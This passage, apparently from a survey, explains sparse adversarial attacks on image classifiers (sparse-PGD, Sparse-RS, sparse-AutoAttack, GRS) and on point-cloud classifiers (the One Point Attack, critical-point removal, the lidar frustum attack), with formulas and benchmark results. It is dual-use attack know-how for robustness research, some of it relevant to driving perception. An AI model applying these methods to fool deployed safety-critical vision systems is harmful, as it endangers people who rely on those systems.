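The colour update has two versions. The projected version updates only the colours of pixels in the mask, which focuses the search on the current selection. The unprojected version updates the colours of all pixels, so a pixel entering the mask already has a colour adjusted using the gradient. Neither version is always better. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks that cap the change to each value (ℓ∞ attacks), with a budget of 20 pixels, the projected version reduced robust accuracy to 9.1% and the unprojected version to 14.6%. On a network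 from the same researchers trained against attacks that limit the overall size of the change (ℓ2 attacks), the projected version reduced it to 6.3% and the unprojected version to 5.8%. PGD<sub>0</sub> reduced robust accuracy to 21.4% and 17.2% on these two networks, respectively.

### Sparse-RS and sparse-AutoAttack

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses no gradients. It starts by setting $k$ random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step it restores some of these pixels, gives the same number of new randomly chosen pixels random extreme colours, and runs the classifier on the result. It keeps the new image only if the loss falls. The loss is the margin or another measure of how strongly the classifier favours the true class.

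Sparse-RS swaps fewer pixels per step as the search proceeds. With a budget of 20 pixels and the setting that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses for networks trained against attacks, it first swaps 16 pixels per step, then eight, and eventually one. This lets it explore widely at first and then improve a selection that already works fairly well.

This attack does surprisingly well compared with attacks that use the gradient. Croce and colleagues reported that it beat every white-box attack of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But its advantage depends on having many iterations. Zhong and Liu found that sparse-PGD was far ahead with fewer than about 1,000 iterations, and also on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where there are many more pixels to choose from.

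With 10,000 iterations, Sparse-RS and sparse-PGD are each stronger on some networks. On one CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, changing 20 pixels reduced accuracy to 5.8% with Sparse-RS and 8.7% with the better version of sparse-PGD. On XCiT, an ImageNet transformer, changing 50 pixels reduced accuracy to 40.3% with Sparse-RS and 30.5% with sparse-PGD. A likely cause of the difference is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are misleading even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients, so masking doesn't affect it, but it also can't benefit when the gradients are good.

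Zhong and Liu therefore combined the attacks into sparse-AutoAttack, which has become the standard test. It runs unprojected sparse-PGD, then projected sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS, for 10,000 iterations each. Once an attack succeeds on an image, the image counts as broken and the test skips the remaining attacks. If computing a gradient takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice, each iteration of either version of sparse-PGD is equivalent to three runs of the classifier, and each iteration of Sparse-RS to one. An image that withstands all three attacks therefore requires the equivalent of about 70,000 runs.

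### Why a gradient mispredicts a whole pixel

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* examines whether a single attack could replace this combination. It treats these attacks as local searches, each with a way of proposing a new image and a rule for accepting it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose images and accepts every proposal, while Sparse-RS proposes images at random and accepts only improvements. Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) combines Sparse-PGD's use of the gradient with Sparse-RS's acceptance rule.

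Each proposal needs checking because gradients describe the effect of small changes, and taking a pixel from dark to fully bright is a large change. Suppose a greyscale pixel has value 0, and the margin initially falls at a rate of 0.5 as the pixel gets brighter. Based on the gradient, raising the pixel to 1 should lower the margin by 0.5. But if the slope increases at a rate of 2 along the way, the margin changes by −0.5 + 1 = +0.5, which makes the attack worse.

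In general, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the margin at pixel $i$ and $v$ the change to its colour. The gradient predicts a change in the margin of $\langle g_i, v\rangle$, the sum over the colour channels of gradient times change. If $\Delta m$ is the true change, then

$$\left|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle\right| \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2},$$

where $C$ is the number of colour channels and $\lambda_i$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the pixel's colour does. A prediction is safe only if it is larger than this possible error. The bound assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, which holds only piece by piece for common networks, so it explains the problem better than it measures it.

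The paper's measurements suggest that the error is often large. After nearly 1,000 steps of a trial search, the researchers altered each pixel the search had not yet changed, one at a time, and compared the true effect with the prediction. On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against dense attacks, the correlation between the two was between 0.10 and 0.28, where 1 would mean perfect predictions. On five ImageNet networks it was between −0.21 and 0.04. On two of these, altering a pixel whose prediction ranked in the best 0.1% raised the margin on average.

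These figures come from images that had survived about 1,000 steps, so they describe the harder cases. Gradients are more useful early in the search. On the nine CIFAR-10 networks, gradient-guided swaps lowered the margin 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as Sparse-RS's random swaps before step 100, and 2.1 to 4.6 times as often before step 1,000.

### How Gradient-guided Random Search chooses its swaps

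GRS keeps $k$ altered pixels at all times and swaps some of them at each step. It ranks the unaltered pixels by an add score, the largest fall in the margin that the gradient predicts from changing the pixel. With $x_{ic}$ for the value of pixel $i$ in colour channel $c$, the score is

$$\Phi_i = \sum_{c} \max\{-g_{ic}(1 - x_{ic}),\; g_{ic}\,x_{ic}\}.$$

The two terms are the gains from raising the channel to 1 and from lowering it to 0. Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the margin's gradients for those channels are −0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Raising red to 1 should reduce the margin by 0.32, setting green to 0 by 0.05 and setting blue to 0 by 0.18. The add score is the sum of these reductions, 0.55, and the best colour is pure red.

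For a pixel $j$ that the attack has already altered by $v_j$, the drop score estimates how much the change is currently contributing:

$$\kappa_j = -\langle g_j, v_j\rangle.$$

A low drop score indicates that the attack can restore a pixel without becoming much weaker. On ImageNet, drop scores were much more reliable than add scores. For the four ImageNet networks trained against dense attacks, the rank correlation with the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for drop scores and 0.06 to 0.12 for add scores.

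GRS therefore follows the two rankings to different degrees. It standardises the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and draws pixels with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the standardised score and $T$ is a temperature. For additions $T$ is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above the average is only about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removals, $z$ is high when the drop score is low and $T$ is 1, so the same difference makes a pixel about 7.4 times as likely to be drawn. One step of the attack then goes as follows:

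1. Draw some altered pixels to restore and the same number of unaltered pixels to change. The number shrinks over time as in Sparse-RS.
2. Give each new pixel the colour that its gradient recommends.
3. Run the classifier on the new image. If the margin has fallen, keep the image and compute new scores from its gradient. If not, return to the previous image.
4. After a rejection, exclude the pixels just tried until the attack next accepts a swap or runs out of pixels to try.

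Using the gradient to choose a colour only requires the right direction in each channel, which is easier than ranking thousands of pixels. Even so, the chosen colour was the best of the eight extreme colours in only 26% to 36% of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 networks, and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

### What happens when every step is accepted

The researchers removed parts of GRS one at a time to see which mattered. Accepting every swap, whether or not it lowered the margin, weakened the attack by far the most. Robust accuracy rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points in five CIFAR-10 tests and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on five ImageNet networks. On a standard ResNet-50, for example, it rose from 3.3% to 27.3% with 50 pixels changed.

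Gradients made a smaller difference. In an earlier version of GRS that performed equally well on CIFAR-10, removing the gradient entirely lowered performance by 1.3 to 5.9 points. Choosing only the colours at random lowered it by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels at random lowered it by 0.5 to 1.3. Allowing GRS to retry rejected pixels lowered performance by up to 4 points on some networks and barely lowered it on others.

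A calculation in the paper shows why rejecting bad swaps matters. It assumes that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, that the attacker may change 20, and that changing ten helpful ones is enough for the attack to succeed. If the gradient gives no information about which pixels are helpful, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average, because it keeps each helpful pixel it finds. The calculation also assumes that the effects of pixels add up, so it leaves out pairs of pixels that help only when changed together.

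The experiment does not show that every attack without this check is as weak. GRS proposes random changes by design and relies on the check to discard the bad ones, so without it GRS accepts those too. On one network, the full GRS left 4.6% of the images unbroken, and GRS without the check left 26.1%. Projected sparse-PGD, which also accepts every step, left 9.4%.

### How few pixels are enough

The main tests of GRS used 1,000 or 2,000 CIFAR-10 images per network and 1,000 ImageNet images. The researchers had used none of these images to choose its settings. Each attack had 10,000 iterations. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for some of the networks, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The names in brackets are the researchers who led each network's training, and the sparse-PGD column gives the better of that attack's two versions.

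| Network | Pixels | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks (Wang) | 20 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks (Rebuffi) | 20 | 15.4 | 18.2 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
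| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 100 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet, XCiT trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

Changing ten pixels, about 1% of the image, fools the standard CIFAR-10 network almost every time. On ImageNet, changing 50 pixels, only 0.1% of the image, reduces the standard ResNet-50's accuracy on the test images to 3.3%.

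Training against dense attacks seems to raise the number of pixels an attacker must change, perhaps threefold, but it doesn't prevent sparse attacks. With 20 pixels, GRS reduced the accuracy of the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained this way to between 3.1% and 11.8%. Zhong and Liu found that eight of the nine classify 85% to 95% of unaltered images correctly. The protection is clearer when the attacker can change fewer pixels. Under the earlier version of GRS, one of these networks had an accuracy of 45.2% with five pixels changed, 22.5% with ten, 9.5% with 15 and 0.4% with 30. The standard network's accuracy was 21.8% with three pixels changed and 0.7% with eight. Networks trained specifically against sparse attacks, which a later section discusses, resist them much better.

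### Where sparse-AutoAttack is still stronger

The researchers compared GRS with sparse-AutoAttack in 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet with 50 pixels. For each setting, they counted the images that only one of the two attacks broke and tested whether the difference could be due to chance. GRS was clearly stronger in eight settings, and the test found no clear difference in nine. GRS also uses three units of computation per iteration, while sparse-AutoAttack uses up to seven. On the three CIFAR-10 networks they timed, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, while running all parts of sparse-AutoAttack took 527 to 699 seconds.

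The exception was the CIFAR-10 network that Sehwag and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks. Sparse-AutoAttack broke 50 images there that GRS missed, and GRS broke 15 that sparse-AutoAttack missed. The earlier version of GRS was still behind after 23,000 steps, so more computing time did not close the gap. Sparse-PGD's unusually strong performance on this network cannot fully explain the result, because it also beat Sparse-RS on several networks where GRS came out ahead.

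Sparse-AutoAttack was also stronger than GRS on the standard ResNet-50 with 100 pixels, a setting outside the main 18. It broke every image that GRS broke and six more. With 50 pixels on the same network, GRS was run three times with different random choices, and Sparse-AutoAttack was clearly stronger than one of those runs. GRS needs gradients, so Sparse-RS remains the better choice of the two when an attacker can see only the model's outputs.

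Using both attacks fools the model on more images than using either alone. On XCiT, sparse-AutoAttack failed on 28.4% of the images and GRS on 26.4%, but both failed on only 23.4%. Even with 10,000 iterations, the best single attack therefore missed at least 3% of the images for which changing 50 pixels can fool the model.

Most of these papers rank their own attack first, which is possible partly because their tests differ. Croce and Hein compare median pixel counts, Cinà and colleagues count colour values with 1,000 iterations, and Zhong and Liu fix a pixel budget and allow 10,000 iterations. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* has the broadest comparison with a pixel budget and runs sparse-PGD, Sparse-RS and σ-zero from their official code, although the designers of GRS ran this test of their own attack.

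### Groups of pixels and segmentation

Some attacks limit the number of groups of pixels they change instead of the number of pixels. A group might be a row, a square patch or any other fixed shape. Such groups resemble a sticker or a damaged strip of a sensor more than scattered pixels do. Zhong and Liu extend sparse-PGD to this case by scoring each possible position of the shape. The attack selects the positions with the highest scores, marks every pixel the shapes cover, and optimises the colours as before. The shapes may overlap, though this wastes part of the budget.

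Restricting the attack to a patch makes it only slightly less effective on an undefended network. On CIFAR-10, changing a single 5 by 5 patch reduced robust accuracy to 1.7%, as did changing two 3 by 3 patches, while changing twenty freely placed pixels reduced it to 0.0%. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, changing one patch of 14 by 14 pixels reduced it to 1.7%. The attack chooses the patch's position as well as its colours, so these figures do not measure the effect of a patch in an arbitrary place. Sparse-RS also handles patches and two-pixel-wide frames around the edge of an image. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* builds groups into a smoothed count instead.

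*SegPAR* addresses segmentation, in which a network assigns a class, such as road or pavement, to every pixel. Each pixel has its own margin, so the attacker no longer has a single margin to push below zero. Changing one pixel can also alter the labels of pixels around it, so the attacker has to choose the pixels whose effects spread furthest.

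## Picking points of a cloud by their influence on the classifier

The simplest sparse attacks on point clouds rank the points by their influence on the classifier. The first removed the top-ranked points, so the attacker did not have to work out where to move them. Later attacks move the points instead, and one moves only a single point.

### Removing critical points

PointNet's critical points are an obvious target, because in the simple design described earlier, deleting any other point leaves the output unchanged. Qi and colleagues saw this as a source of robustness. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, drew the opposite conclusion, since a short list of critical points also tells an attacker what to remove. Their attack searches for the smallest removal that changes the answer:

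1. Find the critical points of the current cloud and rank them.
2. Go down the list, removing each point unless its removal would raise the classifier's confidence in the true class. If the answer is still right at the end, make a new list and continue.
3. Once the answer is wrong, put back every removed point whose return leaves it wrong.
4. If time remains, start again with the points in a different order.

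The third step corrects some of the ranking's mistakes, because a point removed early may turn out to be unnecessary. Wicker and Kwiatkowska prove that the attack finds the smallest set of points to remove if it tries every order. This guarantee has little practical value because even 20 points have $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders. In their ModelNet40 experiments, they limited the attack to five seconds per object.

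The attack also works without access to the network's internals. The attacker deletes each point in turn and counts it as critical if the output changes. On objects cut out of laser scans from KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, this version took 24 seconds per object instead of 5 and lowered PointNet's accuracy by the same amount. The test misses points that tie exactly for a maximum, because deleting only one of them doesn't change the output.

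In the most striking example, removing 32 of 2,048 points (1.6%) made PointNet classify a man in a winter coat as a plant. Most objects were harder to attack. On 200 test objects from ModelNet40, removing a quarter of the points reduced PointNet's accuracy from 82.5% to 17.9%, and removing half reduced it to 4.1%. Removing the same numbers of points at random reduced it only to 79.4% and 78.2%. The paper's headline figure, zero accuracy after removing at most 6.5% of the input, is for VoxNet, not PointNet.

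PointNet withstands the attack longer because another point becomes critical whenever a critical one is removed. Wicker and Kwiatkowska found about 450 to 500 critical points in a typical cloud of 2,048, or roughly a quarter. As noted earlier, about half of the points chosen by Kim and colleagues' attack are critical. If a quarter of all points were critical in their clouds too, the attack would pick critical points twice as often as a random choice would. But their clouds had only 1,024 points, and the critical share is probably higher in smaller clouds because the number of maxima stays the same.

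### Ranking points by gradient

Some critical points matter more than others. One may supply a single maximum and another fifty, and the later layers may hardly use some of those features. *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines a point's contribution as the rise in the classifier's loss when the point is missing. The loss, a measure of error, grows as the probability of the true class falls.

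Deleting a point is an all-or-nothing change, so it has no gradient. Zheng and colleagues replace it with a gradual change, sliding the point towards the centre of the cloud. All the clouds share the same centre after alignment, so a point there should carry almost no information about the shape. To check this, they made thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 of 1,024 points in one and moving the same points to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same class in more than 95% of the pairs.

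If $r_i$ is the distance of point $i$ from the centre and $L$ is the loss, the point's saliency score is

$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^2.$$

The score is positive when sliding the point inwards would increase the loss. The factor $r_i^2$ comes from measuring distance on a rescaled axis, and it favours outer points. If the loss falls at a rate of 0.5 as a point moves outwards, the point scores 0.32 at a distance of 0.8 from the centre, but only 0.08 at 0.4. A single gradient computation gives the scores of all the points.

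Removing one point changes the influence of the others, so the attack recomputes the scores after every five points it removes. On ModelNet40, removing 200 of 1,024 points this way reduced PointNet's accuracy to 44.3%. Removing the points that supplied the most maxima reduced it to 58.1%, and removing random points reduced it only to 87.7%. The saliency scores also work on networks that have no simple list of critical points. Removing 200 points reduced accuracy to 58.5% for PointNet++ and to 64.2% for DGCNN, which computes features from the links between neighbouring points.

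Removing the points with the lowest scores instead raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4%, so the scores also identify points that mislead the classifier. However, 200 points is about a fifth of the cloud, and the removed points tend to form clusters, such as the base of a lamp. Zheng and colleagues note that people also mistake some of the remaining shapes for other objects. In such cases, the classifier's new answer may reasonably describe what is left.

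### Integrated gradients

Tan and Kotthaus (2023), in *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, argue that both these ways of choosing points are flawed. The list of critical points does not reflect what the later layers do with the pooled features, and an ordinary gradient can be zero for an input that had a large effect. They instead use integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's output that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

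Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. Their solution is to start from a neutral input, called the baseline, and average the gradient along the straight line to the real input. With $b$ for the baseline, the attribution of input value $i$ is

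$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions of all the input values add up to the change in the output, $F(x) - F(b)$. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps along the line are enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

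The result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline. A black image is a common choice for image classifiers, but a point cloud has no obvious equivalent, and Tan and Kotthaus's formula doesn't specify one. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove new versions based on different sets of properties.

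Integrated gradients also does not solve the problem of near-ties. Suppose two points have values of 0.90 and 0.89 on a pooled feature, and both values grow proportionally from a baseline of zero. The first is larger throughout, so it receives the whole attribution of 0.90 and the second receives nothing. Shapley–Shubik, an older method from economics, adds the inputs one by one in every possible order and averages their effects. It would give the two points 0.455 and 0.445, which reflects that they are almost interchangeable. But the number of orders grows too fast for this method to be practical on a whole cloud.

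### The One Point Attack

Tan and Kotthaus use integrated gradients to choose a single point and then move it until the classifier's answer changes. The One Point Attack has five steps:

1. Compute the integrated gradients for the original cloud and select the point with the highest attribution.
2. Compute the gradient of the true class's score with respect to every point, and set it to zero for all points except the selected one. This is called masking the gradient.
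3. Move the selected point in the direction that lowers the score. Adam, a standard optimisation method, sets the size of each step.
4. After every 25 steps, compare the average score over those steps with the average over the previous 25. If it has risen, add a small random displacement to the point.
5. Stop with a success when the answer changes. Stop with a failure after a maximum number of steps, or when the score no longer falls and random displacements hardly affect it.

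The mask guarantees that only one point moves, so the attack needs no penalty on the number of points moved. An attacker can add a penalty on distance, but the main results for the One Point Attack do not use one. In an earlier version of the paper, Tan and Kotthaus (2021) report that the attack succeeded on almost all objects with the random displacements but on only 56.1% without them. Following the gradient from the point's original position therefore often fails to change the classifier's answer, even when starting from another position could succeed.

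Tan and Kotthaus drew 25 objects at random from each ModelNet40 class and kept those that the network classified correctly. Moving one point changed PointNet's classification in 98.7% of cases, but the point moved by about 0.85 in a space that runs from −1 to 1 along each axis. The success rate was 99.1% for PointNet++ and 90.9% for DGCNN, with even larger movements. It was much lower, at 52.9%, for PointMLP, a network from 2022 and the most accurate of the four. Tan and Kotthaus suspect this is because part of PointMLP encodes the positions of points relative to their neighbours.

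The table gives the results for all four networks, along with those of a second attack that can move more than one point. Distances are average Hausdorff distances. When an attack moves a single point far out, the Hausdorff distance is the gap between the point's new position and the nearest point of the original cloud, so the point has moved at least that far.

| Network | One Point Attack: success | One Point Attack: distance | Critical Traversal Attack: success | Critical Traversal Attack: average points | Critical Traversal Attack: distance |
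|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.7% | 0.85 | 100% | 2 or 6 | 0.82 |
| PointNet++ | 99.1% | 16.1 | 99.5% | 6 | 8.90 |
| DGCNN | 90.9% | 1.69 | 100% | 3 | 1.48 |
| PointMLP | 52.9% | 1.90 | 99.8% | 13 | 0.98 |

The result for PointNet++ looks less impressive given the distance. Opposite corners of the space are only about 3.5 apart, so a point 16.1 from the rest of the cloud must be far outside the space. The lack of a limit on distance probably also explains the contrast with Liu and colleagues' early sparse attack, which moved up to ten points but rarely fooled PointNet++.

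Moving one point also succeeded in 95.1% of cases on ShapeNet, another collection of computer-aided design models. Like the ModelNet40 results, this was measured on clean design models, so the high success rates don't show how well the attack works on scans.

### Allowing more points

Moving a single point isn't enough to fool the classifier on some objects, so the Critical Traversal Attack adds points as needed. It ranks the points once by integrated gradients and first moves only the top one. If the average score of the true class stops falling or the attempt reaches its step limit, the attack moves the top two points together, then the top three, and so on. It can continue through every point with a positive attribution, though in practice a limit on the total number of steps ends the search earlier. It doesn't add random displacements.

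On PointMLP, this raised the success rate from 52.9% to 99.8%, with an average of 13 points moved. On PointNet, it succeeded on every object, but the paper gives the average number of points as 2 in one table and 6 in another, with identical success rates and distances. The 6 seems more likely, because Tan and Kotthaus write in the earlier version that a very small penalty on distance brings the average down to 3.04, which is lower than 6 but higher than 2.

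Either figure could be above the true minimum. The attack varies only how many points it takes from the top of the list, so it never tries moving the first and fifth points without the three between them. It also keeps the original ranking after points have moved, whereas Zheng and colleagues recompute their scores after every five removals.

### How much the choice of point matters

To test the value of integrated gradients, Tan and Kotthaus ran the One Point Attack on PointNet with two other ways of choosing the point. The success rate was 82.5% with plain gradients, 83.4% with guided back-propagation, which modifies how the gradient passes through the network, and 98.7% with integrated gradients. The average distance was similar in all three cases, between 0.80 and 0.85, so the better result did not come from moving the point much further.

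The better score reduces the failure rate from 17.5% to 1.3%, but even the weakest method succeeds on more than four out of five objects. Much of the attack's strength must therefore come from being free to move the point anywhere. The comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen point, so it doesn't show how much any of these scores improves on random choice.

PointNet's formula suggests why the choice makes a limited difference. If point $i$ moves to a new position $q$, the pooled features of the simple design become

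$$u'_j = \max\left\{ \max_{l \neq i} h_j(p_l),\; h_j(q) \right\}.$$

The second term is the same whichever point moves to $q$, because PointNet processes every point with the same network. The choice of point affects only the first term, which falls for the maxima that the point supplied before it moved. If the new position has a large enough effect, moving almost any point there could produce that effect.

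The choice of points also affects whether the attack can start, because in the simple design gradients cannot move a point that supplies no maximum. A point with a high attribution is more likely to have a useful gradient, and the random displacements can help when that gradient vanishes.

### Why one point can be enough

Tan and Kotthaus attribute PointNet's weakness to how unevenly its points contribute to the answer. They measure the unevenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. With $a_i$ for the attribution of point $i$, $n$ for the number of points and $\bar{a}$ for the average of the absolute attributions, it is

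$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big|\, |a_i| - |a_j| \,\big|}{2 n^2 \bar{a}}.$$

The coefficient is 0 if all points have equal attributions and close to 1 if one point among many has all the attribution. For four points with attributions of 1, 0, 0 and 0, it is 6/8, or 0.75. For PointNet on ModelNet40, it was 0.91. On average, 397 of the 1,024 points had a positive attribution, but only 1.5 fell into the group with the top 20% of attributions. In variants of PointNet that pool features by averaging or adding them, the attributions were spread more evenly and the attack succeeded less often (see the section on defences).

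Uneven attributions explain why losing a particular point can hurt the classifier, but not why the attack has to move it so far. An earlier experiment by Tan and Kotthaus gives a better idea of what the movement does. They tried to find PointNet's ideal example of a class by moving all the points of a cloud to raise that class's score. They got a cloud with a few points stretched far out from the rest, which didn't look like a recognisable object. Integrated gradients gave nearly all of the positive attribution to those points. The experiment failed to explain the class, but it led to the One Point Attack.

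Max-pooling makes this behaviour possible because it doesn't limit how many maxima one point can supply. PointNet's layers are piecewise linear, so once a point has moved far enough in one direction, each of its features either grows steadily or levels off. Suppose the current maximum of a feature is 0.9, and a point's value for that feature is 0.1 and rises by 1.2 for every unit the point moves. The point takes over the maximum after moving about 0.67 units. If hundreds of features grow as the point moves in the same direction, it can take over hundreds of maxima, and the scores then depend mainly on its position. In the full PointNet, a distant point can also distort the realignment of the whole cloud.

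An experiment on images supports the view that unlimited movement is crucial. Tan and Kotthaus applied the One Point Attack to a ResNet-18 and 1,000 MNIST digits. When the chosen pixel had to stay within the valid range of grey values, the attack succeeded on 1.2% of the images. When it could take any value, including ones that no image file can contain, the rate rose to 51.7%. Changing a pixel within bounds is therefore hard to compare with moving a point without bounds, even though both attacks change a single point. But 51.7% is still well below the 98.7% success rate against PointNet. Tan and Kotthaus think part of the difference arises because image networks combine neighbouring pixels while PointNet processes each point separately.

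### Single-point changes as explanations

Tan and Kotthaus see the attack mainly as a way to understand classifiers, and propose that single-point changes can serve as counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been slightly higher. Research on memory and learning suggests that people understand such explanations better when only a few things change. An explanation that moves 1,000 points by tiny amounts is of little use, but one can draw the path of a single point and colour it by the classifier's confidence. Tan and Kotthaus do this for a car that PointNet ends up classifying as a radio, and the drawing shows where along the path the classification changes.

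They also suggest using the attack to compare explanation methods, which is difficult because nobody knows the correct explanation of a network's answer. If a method identifies the most important point more accurately, moving that point should change the answer more often. By this test, integrated gradients is better than the two alternatives.

A weakness of both proposals is that the moved point ends up far from any real object. The loan applicant learns something useful because a higher income is possible, but moving one surface point of a car into empty space does not produce a slightly different car. The path therefore shows how PointNet reacts to a stray point and reveals little about what makes the object look like a car. Tan and Kotthaus also found that "radio" was the most common wrong class overall, and that almost all doors were misclassified as curtains. If one distant point causes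 many different objects to be classified as radios, the explanation cannot depend much on the details of each object.

The same weakness affects the comparison of explanation methods. An attribution describes a point's contribution at its original position, whereas the attack measures the effect the point can have after it moves. A method could therefore score well in this test by finding points that are easy to move rather than those that mattered most to the original answer.

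### Scores for driving scenes

In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) point out that Tan and Kotthaus attacked isolated design models and needed a separate optimisation for every object. Their own attack adapts integrated gradients to detectors that find cars and pedestrians in laser scans of driving scenes. It adds up the attributions from thousands of scenes into one map for each class of object, instead of scoring the points of one object at a time. For cars, the highest values lie mostly along the edges, where the scanner records most of its points. An attacker can prepare these maps in advance and use them on new scenes without access to the detector's gradients.

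The attack changes one-degree-wide wedges of the scanner's view by removing the points in them or shifting those points along the laser's line of sight. This is closer to what someone could do by firing a laser at the scanner, although You and colleagues only simulated the attack. In a test with nearby cars, changing the 30 highest-scoring wedges was enough to make a detector called PointPillars miss every car, while random selection required 50 wedges. A single wedge can contain many points, so the attack changes few directions but not necessarily few points.

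## Optimising the choice of points and their displacement together

Kim and colleagues' attack, which made PointNet classify a bed as a glass box, chooses the points while moving them. Each point has a weight that scales its displacement, and a single optimisation adjusts the weights and displacements together. A point that looked useful early on can therefore drop out once others have moved. The One Point Attack, by contrast, picks a point before moving anything, and the Critical Traversal Attack never revises its ranking of the points.

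### The objective and its relaxation

Each point $p_i$ gets a number $a_i$, which is 1 if the attack selects the point and 0 if it does not, and a displacement $e_i$. The altered cloud consists of the points

$$p'_i = p_i + a_i e_i.$$

The attack minimises the weighted sum from the section on the fewest-points problem, $\lambda_1 \|a\|_0 + \lambda_2 D(P, P') + h(P')$, where $a$ is the list of all the selections and $h$ is the margin loss. Kim and colleagues searched for weights that balanced few points, little distortion and frequent success, and chose $\lambda_1 = 0.15$ and $\lambda_2 = 50$. In their main experiments $D$ is the Hausdorff distance, so with these weights selecting one more point adds as much to the sum as moving the farthest point another 0.003 from the original cloud.

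To make the selection adjustable by gradients, the attack uses the ℓ1 relaxation described in the same section, with a weight $\hat{a}_i$ between 0 and 1 in place of each $a_i$. With $E$ for the list of all the displacements, the problem becomes

$$\min_{\hat{a}, E} \; f = \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{a}_i + \lambda_2 D(P, P') + h(P').$$

The slopes that guide the search are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \hat{a}_i} = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 \frac{\partial D}{\partial \hat{a}_i} + e_i \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial p'_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i} = \lambda_2 \frac{\partial D}{\partial e_i} + \hat{a}_i \frac{\partial h}{\partial p'_i}.$$

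A weight rises when its slope is negative. For that to happen, the point has to lower the margin by enough to outweigh the fixed charge of 0.15 and any charge for distance. Suppose four points look like this partway through a run:

| Point | Length of displacement | Count term | Distance term | Margin term | Slope | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.10 | rises |
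| B | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.10 | falls |
| C | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | falls |
| D | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.50 | −0.30 | 1.35 | falls |

A and B have moved equally far, but only A lowers the margin enough to stay selected. C supplies none of PointNet's maxima, so it has no gradient and has not moved. D lowers the margin the most, but it is also the farthest out. Since the Hausdorff distance depends only on the farthest point, the whole distance penalty of 50 × 0.03 applies to D, and its weight falls until another point is the farthest.

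### The bed from start to finish

For the bed, with its 1,024 points, the attack runs as follows:

1. Set each weight at random to 0.0001 or 0.9999. If both values are equally likely, about 512 points start with each.
2. Compute the slopes and move every weight and displacement a little in the direction that lowers the sum, with a step size of 0.01. Keep the weights between 0 and 1. Repeat this for 250 steps.
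3. Round the weights. A weight of exactly 0 stays 0, and every other weight becomes 1.
4. Move each selected point by its full displacement and leave the rest where they were. For the bed, 15 points move and 1,009 stay.

Once PointNet no longer classifies the cloud as a bed, the margin loss is zero and only the two penalties remain. Minimising them shrinks the weights and displacements until PointNet classifies the cloud as a bed again and the margin loss becomes positive. The search therefore tends to stay near the boundary between "bed" and the wrong class, where successful attacks have the smallest penalties.

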